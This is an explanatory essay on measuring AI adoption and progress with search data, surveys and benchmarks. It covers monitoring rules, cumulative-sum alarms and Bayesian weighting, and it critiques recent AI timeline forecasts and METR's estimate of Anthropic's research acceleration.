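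The choice of search term also matters, partly because AI products change their names. In February 2024 Google renamed its chatbot Bard to Gemini, which is also a star sign. A series for "Bard" falls sharply after the change, while one for "Gemini" includes searches for horoscopes. Searches for "ChatGPT" miss people who use rival products. They can also fall as use grows, since people who have the app on their phones no longer need to search for it.

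Many people also use AI without searching for it by name. Aral and colleagues ran the same 12,000 queries in 2024 and again in 2025. In the United States, the share that Google answered with an AI summary rose from 42% to 67%. Because the queries were identical, the change came from Google, not its users. Over the same period, AI summaries spread from seven countries to 229 but never reached France. In Switzerland, they went from absent to answering over 55% of queries, so comparing search habits in the two countries would be a useful test of how the summaries affect searching.

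Google's AI features can also run several searches to answer one typed question. If Google Trends counted these searches, a topic could appear to gain interest because software was searching for it. An analyst has to establish whether Google Trends counts them before attributing a recent rise to public interest.

Falling searches have also been proposed as an indicator. Ben-Zion, Michaeli and Finkelstein (2026), in *From search to GenAI queries*, found that searches and Wikipedia views for most of the physics topics they examined fell between 2022 and 2025, and fell furthest outside English-speaking regions. Both still rose and fell with the academic year, so the old and new series could still correlate well despite the lower level. Students moving to chatbots would produce this pattern, but the size of the fall is a poor measure of chatbot use. A topic's share of searches also falls when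 people search more for other things, and Google's summaries take visits away from Wikipedia.

### Checking against surveys

A representative survey that Ibrahim and Zaki cite found that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI within two years of ChatGPT's release. A search index can't provide that figure, because an index of 100 may correspond to 4% of the population or 40%. With several rounds of a survey, an analyst can at least check whether searches and use still rise and fall together.

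A large survey can still be unreliable. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) relies on Stack Overflow's annual survey, whose respondents choose to take part. In 2025 the survey replaced its yes-or-no question about using AI tools with one about how often people use them. Responses fell from 89,184 in 2023 to just over 49,000 in 2025. If programmers who rely on chatbots no longer visit Stack Overflow, they are less likely to see its survey, so the results could understate AI use just when it is growing fastest.

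### Dating a sudden event

Discussion and search data work best for comparisons over hours or days, because users, habits and product names change little in that time. If a popular chatbot stops working, searches about the failure should surge long before anyone could run a survey about it.

Google's Trending Now page lists such surges and refreshes about every ten minutes. Unlike Google Trends, it doesn't need search terms chosen in advance, so it can pick up a product that nobody was tracking. Google keeps only seven days of the page's history and has given few testers access to its automated Trends service. *GoogleTrendArchive* (Urman, Hannák and Baumann, 2026) therefore saved the page every day, collecting 7.6 million surges in 125 countries between November 2024 and January 2026.

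Each record in Urman and colleagues' archive has a start time to the minute, and half of the surges lasted no more than 3.3 hours. The start time is when Google's software detected unusual interest, which may be some time after the event itself. About 15% of the records have no end time. Server failures left gaps of roughly 14 days, mostly in September 2025, so a surge may have happened on those days without being recorded. Search volumes are given only in broad bands such as "100K+", so the archive is much better for showing when people noticed something than for measuring how many did.

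## Monitoring an indicator and weighing it in a forecast

Benchmarks, job postings, GitHub counts and search data can all lose accuracy without anyone announcing it. Flu Trends' estimates were too high for more than a year before the error made headlines. A fixed monitoring routine makes such errors hard to miss and makes it harder for an analyst to explain away an awkward result.

### Writing the rules down first

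Suppose an analyst wants to follow AI adoption between surveys by counting visits to chatbot websites. Before looking at any new data, the analyst writes a record like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | Share of adults who used a chatbot in the past week |
| Indicator | Monthly visits to five named chatbot websites |
| Expected link | 10% more visits means about 10% more users |
| Likely ways for the link to break | People switch to phone apps; AI agents visit the sites |
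| Reference measure | Quarterly survey of 2,000 adults |
| Naive baseline | Last survey figure plus the average quarterly change over the past year |
| Recalibrate | When an alarm sounds and the cause looks lasting |
| Retire | After four quarters in a row of doing worse than the baseline |

Without a written account of how website visits relate to adoption, the analyst could read a rise in visits as growing adoption and a fall as people switching to apps. Neither a rise nor a fall would then count as evidence against growing adoption.

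Each month the analyst saves the new download with its date and logs any change to the source, such as a redesigned website or a new bot filter. When a survey comes out, the analyst takes the estimates saved before its release and scores them against the baseline.

A written forecast also has to specify which version of the series will be used to score it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted METR's longest time horizon for the end of the year, with a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. Extending the old trend, a sensible naive baseline for a growing series, gave a little under 20 hours. A month later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) raised the guess to over 100 hours. METR's November figure for public models was up to 27 hours, much closer to the first forecast than to the revision.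 But METR had moved to new, harder tasks by then, so neither forecast can be scored unambiguously.

Saved vintages matter for forecasts too. AI 2027, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, included many numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later added a note that newer data put it at about 75%, and left the old figure in place. They had also reported in February that aggregating individual predictions instead of categories gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, and explained why they preferred the lower figure. Forecasters can avoid having to defend such a choice by picking the averaging method before they see the results.

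The log of source changes helps explain why a forecast moved. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that could replace a company's programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was a switch to METR's new version of its time-horizon series, which showed a steeper trend even for the same AI models. Running the forecast on both versions, with all else unchanged, would show how much of the move came from the switch.

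### The cumulative-sum alarm

A single large error is easy to notice. A run of modest errors in the same direction is easier to miss, and a cumulative sum can catch it. In each period the analyst calculates

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + eₜ − k)

Here eₜ is the standardised error, the estimate minus the reference value, divided by the standard deviation of the errors from a period when the indicator worked well. The allowance k is an amount of error that the analyst is willing to ignore each time. S starts at zero and can't fall below it, so a good spell doesn't build up credit that would hide a later problem. The alarm sounds when S passes a threshold. With k = 0.5 and a threshold of 3, five errors might give:

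| Period | Error e | e − k | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 |

The alarm sounds in the fifth period. None of these errors is remarkable alone, since even an error of 1.6 or more occurs by chance about once in 18 periods. This sum detects only estimates that are too high, so a second sum, with the sign of e reversed, is needed to detect estimates that are too low.

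The threshold is a compromise between false alarms and delay. For independent, normally distributed errors and k = 0.5, the average waiting times are roughly:

| Threshold | Periods until a false alarm | Periods to detect a lasting shift of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 4 |
| 3 | 120 | 6 |
| 4 | 340 | 8 |

With weekly data, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about every two years. An analyst watching 20 such indicators should expect one every six weeks, or twice as many if they watch for errors in both directions. With a quarterly survey, detecting a real shift at the same threshold would take a year and a half, so a threshold of 2 may be better despite the extra false alarms.

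These waiting times are too optimistic when one error resembles the next, as the errors of Flu Trends did. If the correlation between neighbouring errors is 0.5, the variance of their sum over a long stretch is three times what it would be for independent errors, and false alarms become much more common. The analyst can instead feed the alarm only the part of each error that the previous one didn't predict:

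uₜ = eₜ − 0.5 × eₜ₋₁

The drawback is that a lasting shift of 1 in e adds only 0.5 to u after the first period. An allowance of 0.5 would cancel all of it, so k has to be lowered as well. A simpler approach is to run the alarm on data from years when the indicator worked, and raise the threshold until false alarms are acceptably rare.

Flu Trends had a mean absolute error of 0.30 percentage points before the 2012–13 season, which suggests a standard deviation of nearly 0.4. The 1.13-point error in the first week of 2012 was about three standard deviations and would have added 2.5 to S. The estimates had been too high almost every week since August, so S would probably already have been above zero. Even with a higher threshold to allow for correlated errors, the alarm could well have sounded a year before the overshoot.

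### When to recalibrate and when to stop

An alarm should start an investigation, not an automatic recalibration, because some causes, such as a burst of news, are temporary. If the cause is lasting, the analyst refits the relation, gives the result a new version number and resets S to zero. Several recalibrations in the same direction suggest that the relation is drifting, and a model that refits every period may then work better.

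An indicator can also become less informative as models approach the limit of what it can measure. By February 2026, Opus 4.6 could at least sometimes solve 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks in METR's suite that take people more than eight hours. The upper bound of the 95% interval for its time horizon was 12 times the lower bound. A rule to stop quoting horizons once that ratio passed five would have applied in February, three months before METR's own warning.

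A more basic reason to retire an indicator is that its unit no longer means the same thing. Planned Obsolescence raises this possibility for time horizons. One person has to do a one-hour debugging task in one piece, but a team can split a year-long project into many short tasks. If an AI that can reliably manage 80-hour tasks could also divide up larger projects, its time horizon might jump from weeks to years without a comparable jump in ability. Cotra expects this wouldn't fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project. One proposed replacement is the calendar time a large team would need for a project.

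### Joining an old series to its replacement

The safest way to replace an indicator is to run the old and new versions together for a while. Suppose the old series averages 40 during the overlap and the new one averages 50. Multiplying the old values by 1.25 puts them on the new scale.

But adding 10 would also turn 40 into 50, and the choice matters for earlier years. If the old series stood at 20 two years ago, multiplying by 1.25 gives 25, which means the target has doubled since then. Adding 10 gives 30, which means it has risen by two-thirds. The overlap should cover both high and low values where possible, because if the level hardly changes, the overlap can't show which conversion is right.

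The conversion factor is also uncertain, which affects every comparison across the join but not proportional growth within either part. If the factor could be off by 10%, so could the whole old series relative to the new one. These errors accumulate with each join. After three independent joins with a typical error of 10% each, the typical error between the first series and the last is about 17%.

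When the old series ends before the new one begins, nobody can tell how much of the difference between them is real. For example, the last old value might be 40 and the first new value 55. The analyst can still report growth before and after the gap, but should leave the gap visible on the chart.

With benchmarks, an evaluator can create the overlap later by running old models on the new test, as METR did in January 2026. This works only while someone can still run the old models. Search data doesn't offer this option, because nobody can rerun last year's searches.

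### Monitoring without a reference measure

AI capability and the automation of AI research have no regular official figure, so the alarm has no errors to add up. An analyst can still watch for disagreement between indicators. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons inferred from Epoch's capabilities index with the lengths of tasks that models complete 80% of the time in real use inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the inferred horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. For the most advanced models on 1 September, the inferred horizon is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

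Some of the larger, 133-fold gap probably comes from the inference. METR's 27-hour figure is for 50% success, and the horizon at 80% success is shorter. If the steepness β of METR's curve is 1, it is a quarter as long, or just under seven hours. That is about 34 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, close to Naam's figure for matched models. So a gap of more than thirtyfold remains, but 133 is too high unless the September estimate includes unreleased models that are far ahead.

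A constant thirtyfold gap would not mean that either indicator had decayed, because real requests are vaguer than test tasks and sometimes ask for things that can't be done. A changing gap is a better warning. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. Benchmark gains may be carrying over less to real work, or staff may be handing over harder jobs as models improve, which would hold the internal figure down. Rerunning a fixed sample of June's requests in October would help distinguish between these explanations.

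Another check is whether a trend holds within subgroups. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so total growth sped up as Anthropic's share of the revenue rose.

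Suppose one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts with 10 and grows tenfold. Their total revenue goes from 100 to 370, 1,810 and 12,430, growing by factors of 3.7, 4.9 and 6.9. The total's growth rate rises although neither company's does. Anyone who extrapolates that rise assumes the second company can keep growing tenfold once it is the larger one.

Small audits can reveal errors that comparing trends would miss. Checking 50 randomly chosen records by hand each quarter takes a day or two and estimates the proportion that still mean what they used to, to within about 14 percentage points. That is precise enough to notice if half of them no longer do. An audit may also show that an indicator is reliable enough for one use but not another. When ErnestScribbler checked the human working times behind METR's series, the doubling time hardly changed,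 but allowing for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. That error has little effect on a forecast that uses only the growth rate, but it does affect a forecast of when the horizon will reach a particular number of hours.

### How much a doubtful reading should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to include doubt about an indicator in a forecast:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

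The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the reading is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose progress is either fast or slow, and a working indicator would show a sharp rise 80% of the time under fast progress and 20% of the time under slow progress, which gives a ratio of 4. Someone who started at even odds and saw a sharp rise would move to odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% probability, that progress is fast.

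Now suppose the indicator has a 50% chance of being broken, and that a broken indicator would show the rise 60% of the time regardless of the pace of progress.

chance of the rise under fast progress = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7

chance of the rise under slow progress = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

The ratio falls to 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, and belief moves from 50% to only 64%. The reading still counts, but much less.

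The 60% matters as much as the even chance of a fault. If a broken indicator would show a sharp rise only 5% of the time, the ratio would still be 3.4 and belief would reach 77%. An analyst therefore has to consider how this particular indicator would behave if it were broken. GitHub commits can soar because agents save their work more often, so a broken indicator would show a rise in commits. A sudden fall would be harder to attribute to a fault, unless many teams had begun to combine their commits.

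This calculation assumes that the indicator is equally likely to be broken under fast and slow progress. But fast progress may itself break indicators, for example by making developers unwilling to work without AI in a trial. An analyst who believes this should use different fault probabilities for fast and slow progress.

### Several indicators, one cause

If three independent indicators each have a likelihood ratio of 1.75, their ratios multiply to 5.4, and a 50% probability rises to 84%. Indicators of AI progress are rarely that independent. When an AI company makes a coding agent free for a month, commits, online discussion and searches for the product all rise, even though the agent has not become more capable.

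Suppose the same fault would break all three indicators at once and, 60% of the time, make all three show the rise. If they work, each responds separately. Then

chance of three rises under fast progress = 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.556

chance of three rises under slow progress = 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.304

The ratio is 1.83, which moves belief to 65%, so the two extra indicators have added one percentage point. Agreement among the indicators rules out separate faults but is almost no evidence against a shared one. An analyst would learn more from a single indicator with a different weakness. It helps to list where each indicator's raw data come from, who controls them and what event could distort them, and then to count indicators that share an entry as little more than one indicator.

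### The AI Futures Project's November update

The AI Futures Project's forecasts show these problems in practice. Its original model used METR's time horizons to predict when an AI could replace a company's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) saw two serious weaknesses in this approach: nobody knew what time horizon such an AI would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and people disagreed about whether the trend would steepen. In August they added two indicators, revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes programmers at AI companies. They preferred uplift and extrapolated the amount above 1, so a rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2 counts as a doubling, from 0.5 to 1.

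METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled, with about 80% of the acceleration due to AI. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used this in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to estimate a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. They say the METR report changed their minds more than any other source. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than have the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028.

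They used several methods to date the superhuman researcher:

| Method | What it relies on | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste (judgement about what to try) | Recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift | People's own reports of their speedup | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's automation levels | Anthropic's chart of how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
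| Extend the uplift gained per index point | Epoch's index and assumptions about past uplift | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Assumption that software progress can keep accelerating by itself | During 2027 |
| The group's own model, filtered | METR's estimate of the acceleration due to AI | February 2027 |

Five of the six methods point to 2027, but their evidence is not independent. METR's estimate comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, so the filtered model and the extension of the recent pace share much of their evidence. Anthropic also supplied the chart of automation levels. The mid-2028 and December 2027 dates both rely on self-reported speedups. Davidson's model gives a date only if software progress can feed on itself, so it offers no evidence for that condition.

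Filtering also treats METR's estimate as roughly correct, because the group kept only the runs of its model that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration. When the runs also had to match a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the predicted date moved later. A forecaster could instead mix the filtered and unfiltered forecasts, weighting the filtered one by how much METR's figure can be trusted.

The group had recorded its earlier forecast, which shows how surprising the new figure was. Three months before, even its most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. Suppose METR's reading is four times as likely if the true figure is at least 1.7 as it is if the true figure is lower. Odds of 4 to 96 then become 16 to 96, a chance of only 14%. Accepting the 1.7 therefore requires trusting METR's reading much more than that, or trusting the August model much less. The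 group mainly doubted its model and looked for what had gone wrong, but reached no firm conclusion. That is defensible, because the August model relied on indicators with known weaknesses, but a reading this surprising should also be checked.

### METR's estimate under scrutiny

METR's central estimate from the index is 1.9 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate drops to 1.4 when other developers' models are included, and METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If 1.4 were the right figure and AI caused 80% of the acceleration, the speedup due to AI would be about 1.3-fold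 instead of 1.7-fold.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different groups of models. A one-off jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier slope, also fitted well. METR had argued against a jump with no acceleration at all, but not against this mixture. The distinction matters for a forecast because a jump from a larger model doesn't repeat every few months. With so few models on the chart, the data can't settle it.

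The number also has consequences for Anthropic, whose safety policy sets a threshold at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Anthropic told investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Setting the threshold in advance is good practice, but it puts the indicator under the pressure Goodhart's law describes, and Anthropic controls both the index scores and what METR may publish about them. There is no sign that the scores have been distorted. METR took no payment for the work, apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

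### Computing power as a rival cause

The most important objection concerns the 80%. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models doesn't explain the acceleration. But METR didn't rule out faster growth in the computing power companies use to run experiments, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*. Tadepalli had at first largely endorsed METR's findings.

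The argument uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45

Doubling both labour and computing power doubles the rate of progress, while doubling labour alone raises it by only 46%. If AI makes researchers more productive, a sensible company will give them more computing power to test their ideas, so the two will tend to rise together. Tadepalli (2026) calculates in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that accounting for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below 50%.

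The calculation assumes that Anthropic did increase its experimental compute in this way, which outsiders can't check. "Due to AI" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power only because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. The distinction between direct and indirect effects still matters for a forecast, because AI may keep improving researchers' productivity as it gets better, but a company can't sustain faster growth in its spending on computers forever.

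### Self-reported speedups

Tadepalli also doubts reports of how much AI speeds up individual researchers. METR describes informal polls in which Anthropic's staff chose emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work, and the reported speedup reached 12-fold in October. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence.

By Tadepalli's calculation, a company whose researchers were really seven times faster would rather lose 98% of them than give up its best AI models. When OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to use the latest AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. Tadepalli converts this into a speedup of about 1.3-fold, which in Greenblatt's model would make overall progress only 10% to 12% faster.

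That is a better question than the one in the emoji poll, but the two answers aren't directly comparable. The researchers worked at another company and compared new models with GPT-5.2, so the 1.3 excludes any help from GPT-5.2 itself. Tadepalli expects the true effect to be somewhat larger. The size of the disagreement is still a reason to give little weight to forecasts that extrapolate self-reported speedups.

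### From faster research to superintelligence

Even a correct estimate for AI research wouldn't show how soon AI will surpass experts in everything else. The AI Futures Project's model treats surpassing them as another milestone of AI research. Tadepalli notes that people who expect a longer wait usually dispute this step, because progress in other fields may require data that are slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on this, so the 35% to 65% forecast also depends on an assumption that the November data didn't test.

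Davidson, whose toy model the group used, is less confident than the group about what happens after AI automates AI research. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better models provide more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first link is much stronger than previously estimated, but has updated less on the other two. METR's report is evidence against the view that extra labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power, but it doesn't test the milder view that a shortage of computing power will limit progress to several times today's pace.

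Past forecasts are a reason not to lean too far towards the sceptics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of forecasting world events, underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and those who overestimated it, slightly, were mostly company leaders. These forecasts all covered the same 18 months, so their shared error is closer to one piece of evidence than to many. The AI Futures Project has erred in both directions, since its 2025 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred and its August model fell behind METR's estimate.

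In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. His difference from the AI Futures Project is smaller than it sounds. A forecaster who gave a 25% chance before the METR report would move to 57% if the report has a likelihood ratio of 4, but only to 37% if doubts reduce the ratio to 1.75. Whether a forecaster calls the event "likely" can therefore depend on how far they trust one indicator.

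Some of the disagreement can be tested with data. Anthropic could publish how fast its experimental compute has grown since October 2025, which would show whether it grew as much as Tadepalli's explanation requires. If extra compute caused most of the acceleration, progress should slow when compute growth returns to its old trend. The filtered model's median date, February 2027, is less than three months away, so the group will soon be able to score at least one of its methods.
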